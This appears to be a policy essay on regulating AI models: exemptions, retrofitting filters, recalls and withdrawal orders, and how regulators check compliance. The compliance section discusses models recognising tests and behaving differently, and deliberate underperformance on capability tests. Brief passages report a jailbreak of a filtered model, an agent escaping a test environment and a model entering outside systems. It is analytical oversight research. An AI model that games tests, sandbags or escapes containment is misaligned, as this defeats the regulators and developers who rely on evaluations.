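The EU's first cut-off doesn't seem to have caused much of a rush among the leading developers. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later, so both narrowly missed the extra two years to comply that models released before 2 August received. They could probably have launched a week earlier if the exemption had been worth much to them. But this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to stricter rules, because the duties were mostly about documents and risk management, and the Commission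 could not enforce them for another year. Developers would have a much stronger reason to hurry if the rules required a filter that drove away many of their customers.

The December 2027 cut-off for sensitive high-risk uses will be a better test, because a company that sells hiring software can gain a lasting exemption by putting one unit on the market before that date. It would be useful to know how many systems first go on sale that November and how many of them are unfinished.

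A firm might also present a new model as an update to an old one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model doesn't count as new when its developer trains it further, so a developer could keep improving a model from before August 2025 and still claim the later deadline.

For high-risk systems, a significant design change ends the exemption, so firms have a reason to call their changes minor or to avoid making them. Electricity companies behaved similarly under New Source Review. They could do routine maintenance on an old plant without meeting the new standards, but a major modification that raised emissions would require the plant to meet them. In 1999 the federal government brought cases against several companies, accusing them of passing off major upgrades as routine work. Stavins adds that the rule discouraged other owners from making their plants more efficient.

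AI developers could face a similar choice when they find a flaw in an old system. If repairing the flaw might count as a significant change, leaving it alone may be legally safest. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, explain that allowing more upgrades doesn't solve this, because it encourages some useful improvements but also lets owners keep modernising an old plant when replacing it would have been better. They argue that fairness does not justify an exemption without significant limits.

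### Limits on an exemption

The simplest way to limit the exemption is to give it an expiry date, which works even when a developer disguises a new model as an update. But the exemption has to be short compared with the time the product stays in use. Four months is short for a hosted model, but two years is longer than OpenAI will have offered GPT-5. Two years might be too little time to redesign, test and replace a medical device.

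Regulators could instead limit how much people use the exempt product. The United States Code, for example, exempts up to 325 replica vehicles a year per low-volume manufacturer. An AI law could let a developer send up to 1 percent of its requests to older models. For a developer that handles 100 million requests a day, that leaves a million for researchers and people attached to the old version. Like a yearly percentage based on usage, the cap would work better for unmarked text than for deliberate attacks, and nobody could enforce it for downloaded copies.

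Ending the exemption when someone modifies the product works best if the change is obvious. A US provision, reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile, applies new limousine safety rules to anyone who lengthens a car after its first owner has bought it. Retraining a model is harder to detect and classify than lengthening a car. A regulator could at least say that adding or strengthening a safeguard never ends the exemption, so that developers have no legal reason to delay these improvements. It would then have to stop developers from bundling them with a large increase in the model's abilities.

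For the most severe risks, the best answer is no exemption. The EU already takes this approach to banned practices. US law usually holds vehicles to the standard in force when they were built, but the transport secretary can require those operated by commercial carriers to meet a higher one. An AI model that can seriously help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer released it a week before the law. Limiting the requirement to models with that ability would leave most old models unaffected.

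Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, argue that regulators should set the strictness of a rule for new products and the limits on the exemption for existing ones together, because a strict rule achieves little if few new products ever come under it. Suppose a filter is required only on new models, where it stops 99 percent of dangerous requests. If new models receive 60 percent of all such requests, the filter stops about 59 percent overall. A weaker filter required on every model would stop 90 percent, and the gap would widen if attackers switched to the exempt models.

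## Adding safeguards to models already in use, and withdrawing them

When an exemption ends, someone has to change the old product or take it out of use. US law makes carmakers change vehicles already on the road mainly through recalls, which apply when a vehicle has a safety defect or didn't meet a standard in force when it was built. A retrofit is a change required by a new rule, even if nothing is wrong with the old product.

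### Recalls, and one true retrofit

A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. It must then write to owners and repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price. The remedy is free unless the vehicle was first sold more than 15 years earlier. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, though carmakers start most of them. The duty covers faults that regulators did not foresee, because a car can pass every test in the standards and still have a defect.

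Many owners of recalled cars never bring them in for repair. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that carmakers had repaired about 65 percent of recalled vehicles on average since 2000. In the largest recall in US history, carmakers recalled about 67 million Takata air bag inflators. Heat and humidity could degrade the propellant in these inflators over the years, so that in a crash the metal housing could burst and throw fragments at the driver. The ruptures killed at least 28 people in the United States.

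Nobody could make that many replacements at once, so from 2015 NHTSA ran the recall much like a phase-in schedule. Older cars in hot, humid states came first because their inflators were the most likely to burst. Some drivers received a new inflator of the same type as a stopgap and had to return later for another. In 2016 the agency told owners of certain 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras to stop driving them until they were repaired, after tests suggested that as many as half of their inflators could rupture in a crash. Around six million vehicles still needed the repair in 2024.

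Remote software updates remove the trip to the dealer, but an update can reach almost every car and still leave much of the problem in place. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent new software to all of them. NHTSA opened a second investigation four months later because crashes had continued. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

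True retrofit mandates are rare. One covers truck trailers, which other drivers may not see at night in time to avoid a collision. Heavy trailers built since December 1993 had needed reflective markings. In March 1999 the Federal Highway Administration, which then regulated trucking companies, gave those companies until June 2001 to add reflective tape or reflectors to their older trailers. NHTSA estimated in 2001 that the tape cut side and rear collisions with trailers in the dark by 29 percent. The tape was easy to add because it sticks to any trailer without engineering work. The owners were businesses that already had to maintain their equipment, and inspectors could check the tape at the roadside.

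Stability control had none of those advantages. A car without it was not defective, so manufacturers had no duty to recall it, and NHTSA's power over vehicles already in use extends mainly to commercial ones. NHTSA put the cost of equipping a new car that also lacked anti-lock brakes at $479. At that price, retrofitting 100 million older cars would have cost about $48 billion, nearly 50 times the yearly cost of the rule for new cars, and tuning the system for each old design would have added to the cost. Retrofitting a car halfway through its life would also have provided only about half the benefit of equipping a new one.

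### What a developer can add to a hosted model

Developers can add many safeguards to hosted models already in use without changing the models' weights.

| Change | Further training of the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | None, though the filter itself needs training | Blocks some legitimate requests |
| Monitoring for patterns of misuse | None | The developer keeps users' conversations for a time |
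| Identity checks | None | Delay, lost privacy and the exclusion of people who cannot prove who they are |
| Limits on tools, such as running code | None | Automated work that relies on those tools stops |
| Teaching the model to refuse | A modest amount | Fresh tests, and possible changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Unlearning, which tries to suppress particular knowledge | A modest amount | May hide the knowledge without removing it |
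| Removing hazardous material from the training data | A new model, from pre-training onwards | Months of work and a very large bill |

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback for risky requests, shows what the first few rows involve in practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The company set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes the filters more likely to catch dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

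Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic did not yet have a filter that could reliably tell such a person from a medical researcher. The company therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that, in the company's tests, sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. To build it, staff rewrote the filter's rules, consulted outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. Anthropic estimated that holding the model back until the safeguards had improved would have delayed its release by weeks or months.

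This reverses the order of a vehicle phase-in, since protection was broadest on the first day and the public's access grew as the filter improved. This order suits a hazard where one failure could be catastrophic, provided that the weaker model's answer is usually good enough, which it often isn't for professional biologists. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model after the August update, so Fable 5 remained unusable for drug development. Anthropic has since opened a programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on some models once it has verified who they are.

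Fixing a single weakness is quicker than fixing safeguards for a whole subject. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Users can also lose track of which model they are getting. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld confidential questions because Anthropic required every user to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when one set of safeguards, on requests about developing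 frontier language models, took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made these safeguards visible. A business that has tested its software on one model needs to know when another is answering, so a law that requires filters on existing models should also require a notice each time a filter intervenes.

Filters leave the dangerous ability in the model, where anyone who steals the weights can use it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out that Fable 5 can hack as well as Mythos without its filters. For an old model whose theft would be a serious danger, better security for the weights may therefore be more urgent than a better filter.

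### Whether an old model must be trained again

Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, as the last row of the table shows. This requirement worried developers, some of whom no longer had full records of their training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said these developers are "not required to conduct retraining or unlearning of models" where this is impossible for actions already taken, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

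In return, a provider that relies on this must ensure that such cases are "clearly disclosed and justified in the copyright policy" and in the public summary of the training content. For example, a developer that had lost the records of one dataset would have to state in both documents that it could not describe the data fully, and explain why.

Both of those documents concern what went into the model rather than how dangerous it is, so the relief seems aimed mainly at copyright and record-keeping. A provider whose old model poses systemic risk still has to assess and reduce that risk by the deadline. If the model is hosted, the provider can often reduce it with filters and access limits. The guidelines do not settle what happens if only retraining would reduce the risk enough. The Commission could then ask for other measures or for the model's withdrawal, and withdrawal may be cheaper for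 the developer than retraining.

The leniency is also less legally secure than the deadline. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer can reasonably use them for planning, but a court could later interpret the duty more strictly.

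### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Even a willing developer could not complete a recall of downloaded weights, because nobody keeps a list of who has them. Car recalls rely on registration records, which give the manufacturer an address for most owners.

Other firms can still limit the model's spread. Sites that host models can delete its files and altered copies of them, and cloud companies can stop running it for customers. Losing cloud access would affect most ordinary users, who would rather rent a model than buy the hardware to run it. Deletion also makes the weights harder to find for anyone who didn't save them in time, but a determined attacker probably has a copy already or knows someone who does. A better successor may draw more people away from the old version than any deletion, but not those who prefer the old one because its safeguards are easy to remove.

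Since nobody can add a safeguard to these copies later, researchers have tried to build in tamper-resistant safeguards, which take substantial resources to remove by further training. Most existing safeguards are not tamper-resistant. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes unlearning methods that obscured hazardous knowledge without erasing it, so a small amount of further training brought it back.

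Filtering the data before pre-training has looked more promising, since a model never trained on the material has to learn it from scratch. In the experiments of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted harmful retraining more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. The paper added that good data for such retraining may be expensive and need expert help to assemble.

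Two papers from October 2026 disagree about the value of that result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing only the mathematical form in which its weights were stored. If that is right, the resistance arose because that version of the model was hard to train, and the missing knowledge may have contributed little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still counts strict filtering as the most durable safeguard so far. It found that filtering had a greater effect on larger protein models, which is encouraging, but protein models are very different from chatbots. Both papers treat protecting open weights as an unsolved problem.

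A regulator therefore cannot yet specify a technique and rely on it to keep working. It can require a developer to retrain its own model for harmful purposes before release and test how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. No other frontier open-weight model was known to have had such tests reported by its developer before release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). These tests cannot prove that nobody will later find a better way to make a model dangerous, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that worst-case behaviour is hard to estimate.

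Researchers have also proposed encrypting weights so that they run only when someone with authority supplies a key. The key holder could then refuse, which would restore a kind of recall. But encryption would also take away much of what people value in an open model, and nobody has shown it working at frontier scale. Until someone does, a legislature has to treat the release of weights as its last chance to impose a safeguard. If it gives an open-weight model a two-year grace period, the most dangerous copies may never have the safeguard.

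### Who can order a correction or a withdrawal

The US government has already forced frontier models off the market, using an export-control law written for another purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after officials had learned of the Amazon report, the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this an unprecedented recall of an AI model, and reported that the company thought it disproportionate.

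Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the report. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results make the order look excessive, but they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. The order gave outsiders little information to judge it by. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter had not described its security concern in any detail.

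The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with a defined procedure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding.

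Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. If a final order followed directly on a provisional one, a model could be unavailable for 135 days. Anthropic released two new versions of Opus in less time than that in 2026, so for a hosted model, a suspension that long could amount to permanent withdrawal.

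The June case might not have met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if that help is not publicly available elsewhere, so Anthropic's results with other models would have been a strong defence. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still argue that an export-control order had some other basis.

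Most problems fall well short of an imminent catastrophe. Trahan's November revisions would let officials order specific corrections, an option between a warning and a suspension. This is closer to a vehicle recall, in which the carmaker repairs the fault and people keep their cars. Like a rule for misuse filters, such an order would work best if it specified the result, such as stopping a particular attack, and left the method to the developer.

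Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials can require | How long it lasts |
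|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | A safety defect, or a breach of the standard in force at manufacture | Free repair, replacement or refund | Free remedy for vehicles up to 15 years old |
| June 2026 export-control order | National security | An end to access by foreign nationals | Until the government lifted it, after 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction, including of internal use | 45 days, or 90 for a final order |
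| EU AI Act | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed limit |

An expiry date protects a developer from officials who forget to lift an order or don't want to. It works less well for an old model that nobody intends to repair, because the model will be just as dangerous when the order expires after 90 days. The EU's open-ended power handles that case better, but developers then depend more on the Commission's restraint and the courts for protection. Neither kind of order can make people delete weights they have downloaded and kept private.

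Governments and developers also lack an agreed measure of how serious a weakness must be to justify an order. Anthropic has begun drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Companies should not decide the scores alone, since a low score keeps their products on sale. But a public scale would have made the June dispute much easier to follow.

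### What withdrawal does to users

A hosted model can be withdrawn from every customer's software within minutes, whereas a recalled car usually stays on the road until its owner has it repaired. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and businesses that had built on Fable 5 had no time to test a replacement. The damage was probably limited because they had had the model for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept running. If the order had come after a year of use, it could have stopped customer service, software development and research at thousands of firms.

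Withdrawing a model can also reduce safety. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks or more, while any attackers using a different model kept theirs. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would intrude on every user's privacy, but without them an order that covered only some users cut off access for all.

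Restricting one subject is often a better first response than withdrawing the whole model. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and 3 percent of them concern biology. Sending those to a weaker model for the 59 days between Fable 5's launch and its August update would affect 177 million requests, most of which would still get an answer. Switching off the service for 18 days would affect 1.8 billion. Restricting a subject fails if the danger does not come from recognisable requests, for instance if the model acts against its users' instructions or an attacker can bypass every filter. In those cases the developer has to switch the model off and then repair it.

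When the risk is serious but not urgent, advance notice can prevent much of the harm of withdrawing a model. A regulator could give businesses three months to move off an old model that lacks a required safeguard, and close it to new customers immediately. Large customers can also prepare by regularly testing their software on a second model, preferably from another company. This costs money every month and will seem wasteful until they need the second model. Hospitals and power companies should probably have to do it anyway, because a regulator will find it much harder to order the withdrawal of a dangerous model if patients depend on it.

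## Checking that developers comply

Officials can order a repair or a withdrawal only if they find out that something is wrong. In the car industry, US self-certification and European type approval have both missed serious faults. Checking AI models is even harder, because many of them can detect when someone is testing them.

### From the published test to the recall

US enforcement of car safety standards starts with a published test. The stability control rule, for example, sets out a steering manoeuvre that a carmaker, its competitors and NHTSA can all run in the same way. The carmaker chooses how to check that its cars would pass, then attaches a permanent label to each one certifying that it meets the standards, without having to send NHTSA any results first.

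NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. If manufacturers supplied the cars, they could prepare them specially for the tests. Testing is expensive, so the agency checks only a small part of the market each year.

A phase-in also gives NHTSA a count to check. Part 585 of its regulations required manufacturers to report within 60 days of the end of each production year, by 30 October. For the side-impact rule, a manufacturer had to report the production figures behind its target, the number of vehicles that met each test, and any vehicles for which it wanted early credits. The reports contained only totals, but the manufacturer had to keep, until the end of 2018, the vehicle identification number of every vehicle it counted. Because each number identifies a single vehicle, an inspector could ask for the list behind a reported total and examine a few of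 the vehicles on it.

When a car fails a compliance test, the manufacturer normally has to recall the model at its own expense, unless it persuades NHTSA that the failure has no real bearing on safety. It may also owe a civil penalty for each vehicle. The total penalty for a related series of violations is capped at about $136 million, which a firm reaches after about 5,000 vehicles at $27,168 each. For a popular model, the cost of the recall is often the bigger deterrent.

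Under European type approval, the manufacturer submits a representative car to a national authority. A testing company runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them. Once the authority approves the type, the manufacturer certifies that each car it builds matches the approved one, and the authority checks production from time to time. This process can catch a fault before anyone buys the car. However, the manufacturer chooses which country's authority to apply to and pays the testing company, so the authority and the testing company both have a reason to be lenient.

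### The car that recognised its test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. Two were Volkswagens that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

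In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained why Volkswagen cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. Their engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, and the speed follows a fixed pattern. The software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down in ordinary driving. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

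The EPA, unlike NHTSA, approves vehicles before sale, so Volkswagen had deceived the regulators who approve cars in both the United States and Europe. Buying cars from dealers and repeating the official test wouldn't have exposed the deception either, since every car had the same software. That method shows whether the cars on sale match the one that passed. To find out whether a car behaves differently outside the test, someone has to test it under different conditions, as the West Virginia researchers did.

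The EPA's power to refuse approval did eventually help. For more than a year, Volkswagen offered other explanations and even recalled cars for a software update that did little. It admitted the deception only after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The EU has since added an on-road emissions test and required national authorities to check cars already on sale.

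### Models that recognise theirs

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This is probably because its training data include many descriptions of AI tests and because test questions often look artificial. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and often identified their exact purpose.

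In another 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. The probe may partly have picked up differences in style, and an internal difference doesn't prove that the model acts on it. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable.

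This awareness is difficult to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model used to generate the "real use" transcripts could change which models seemed most aware. A prompt that drew out one model's awareness very well could do little better than chance with another. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a model is unaware just because it answers "no" to a standard question. The benchmark also scores how easily models recognise particular tests, so regulators could use it to drop the most obvious ones.

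The effect on a pass mark can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *u* of real cases, recognises a share *q* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The test then measures

*m* = (1 − *q*) × *u*

A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of tests could have a real misbehaviour rate as high as 10 percent if it recognises 80 percent of the tests, or 40 percent if it recognises 95 percent. These worst-case figures assume that the model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. Many models that notice a test probably behave much the same anyway, but a regulator cannot tell from the test score alone whether this is one of them.

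A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities will seem too weak to need safeguards, and its developer may never learn that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

Misuse filters are less exposed to this problem. A separate filter screens users' requests, and a skilled tester's disguised request for help with a weapon looks much like an attacker's. The pass marks in the illustrative filter schedule would therefore be more trustworthy than one for hidden misbehaviour. The people running the filter could still cheat as Volkswagen did, by identifying the testers' accounts and making the filter stricter for them.

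### What a developer would have to show

A carmaker can point to a part bolted into a car. For a hosted model, an inspector needs evidence for four separate claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Design documents, source code and a demonstration | The developer may have built it but not switched it on |
| It runs on the version users reach | Configuration records, logs of live traffic and requests from ordinary accounts | An older version or another firm's cloud service may lack it |
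| It works against capable misuse | Attacks by skilled outside testers, and incident reports | A later attacker may find something the testers missed |
| It stays on after updates | A record of every change, repeat tests and unannounced sampling | Someone may switch it off between two samples |

The developer produces most of the records, so an inspector needs a way to check them. One method is to send 500 requests at known times from accounts the developer can't identify, then ask for the logs, which should contain a filter decision for each request. If 20 decisions are missing, either the logs are incomplete or some users are getting answers without the filter.

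Inspectors who sample requests at random, like attackers who keep trying, take longer to find small gaps than large ones. If 1 percent of traffic is unfiltered, 300 random requests have a 95 percent chance of finding the gap. If only 0.1 percent is unfiltered, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 requests. Inspectors should therefore also check the places where gaps are likely, such as older versions, new features and access through other companies.

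Testing whether the filter works takes more skilled labour. To be 95 percent confident that attackers can succeed at no more than 2 percent of forbidden tasks, testers would have to fail at 149 randomly chosen tasks in a row. At ten tries per task and half an hour per try, this would take 745 hours, or about 19 weeks of one person's time. Software can automate many of the attacks, but someone still has to invent new ones and judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

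Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of. They are more useful when compared with user complaints and outside researchers' discoveries. If outsiders find most of a developer's serious incidents first, its own monitoring is not working.

Regulators would need legal authority to open accounts under other names for unannounced sampling, because most developers forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards and some now check users' identities. Developers would often detect the testing through their monitoring and close these accounts. Inspectors should count each closure in the developer's favour and continue testing from a new account.

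### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would rely mainly on private organisations to check developers. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to records, systems and staff, though the developer could stop it from copying documents or taking notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

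The audit checks whether a developer follows a framework that it wrote itself. A developer that promises one outside test of its filter a year and carries it out gets a clean report, while one that promises twelve and completes ten has departed from its framework, even though it did far more testing. This gives developers a reason to promise less, unless the government's minimum requirements for frameworks are demanding. The first auditor may also have little to examine, because the deadline for hiring the auditor is the same day that the framework is due.

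A licensed independent verification organisation would have to judge whether a very large developer's framework and precautions were good enough. The bill requires precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

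The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. A developer could release several models between reports. The bill partly deals with this by giving the verifier seven days to send a supplementary report once it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

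If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier decides, so a cautious verifier could spend weeks gathering evidence first.

A developer that broke the audit or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue, would be higher for any company with revenue above about $12 billion.

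The July text penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, refuses it access or misleads officials, but it does not clearly penalise one that receives a recommendation, replies honestly and on time, and then changes nothing. Regulations under the bill could close this gap, as could the power in Trahan's November revisions to order specific corrections.

Supporters of outside checks liked the bill anyway. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, called it the most complete federal framework of its kind so far. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases but wanted improvements. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique, points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft. Employees could send confidential reports to the government, but the bill would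 not protect their jobs if the company found out. This omission is serious because an employee may know long before an auditor's next visit that someone has switched off a filter.

### What the EU's AI Office has done

The European Commission has more direct powers and has already used some of them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrections, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for firms that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers.

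The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv at the time that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

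By October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported that Brussels had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Days later, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

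Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, while most of the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the EU market. None of the published accounts mentions a fine or a compulsory evaluation of a model. Four months is too short to call the powers a failure, but so far the Office has mostly asked for paperwork, which is weak evidence that a filter works.

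Staffing will limit how much more the regulator can do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough people to investigate a few serious cases each year, but it is far too few to test every update from 30 providers.

### A developer's word or an official's approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process for frontier models based on the one the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft before they can carry passengers.

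1. A developer that wants to train a model above a compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that its security is adequate.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
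4. If the model passes, the regulator allows its release on stated conditions, including safeguards that must stay in place afterwards.

The case for approval is strongest where mistakes are irreversible. *Certified Safe* describes a liquid medicine that an American company put on sale in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A recall can't help someone who has died, or retrieve a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters when the developer knows far more about the model than the regulator. Because the process starts before training, it covers internal use and the risk of theft, which a check at release would miss.

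But approval depends on reliable tests. The main challenges listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and finding trustworthy experiments for each. If models recognise that they are being tested, an official certificate could make people overconfident. For hidden misbehaviour, a regulator in 2026 would have very little to base an approval on.

Reviewing models before release would also delay them. The 1938 drug law gave officials 60 days to block a new medicine, and Congress later extended this to 180. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release three newer versions of Opus during a 180-day review. Companies might respond by making fewer, larger releases, which would be harder to assess, or by using their best models only internally.

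The aviation record is also less reassuring than it first appears. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but that figure excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had approved the design but left much of the detailed checking to Boeing's employees. A regulator with a few dozen AI specialists would probably have to rely on developers even more.

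President Trump chose a much weaker form of advance checking. His executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reports. Voluntary reviews can start quickly and let officials learn how to test models, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Self-certification is reasonable for duties such as incident reporting, where mistakes are easy to correct, and for most filters against ordinary cybercrime, provided that someone spot-checks the filters without notice. Prior approval is worth the delay for a model that might give serious help with a biological weapon, because the regulator can test for that danger. To prevent a queue, the law could allow release if the regulator raised no objection within 30 days, but an overworked regulator would then let models through without reviewing them. Letting the regulator extend the deadline once,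 if it publishes its reasons, would reduce that risk.

### Who checks, who pays and what the public sees

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. The most useful evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories polluted less.

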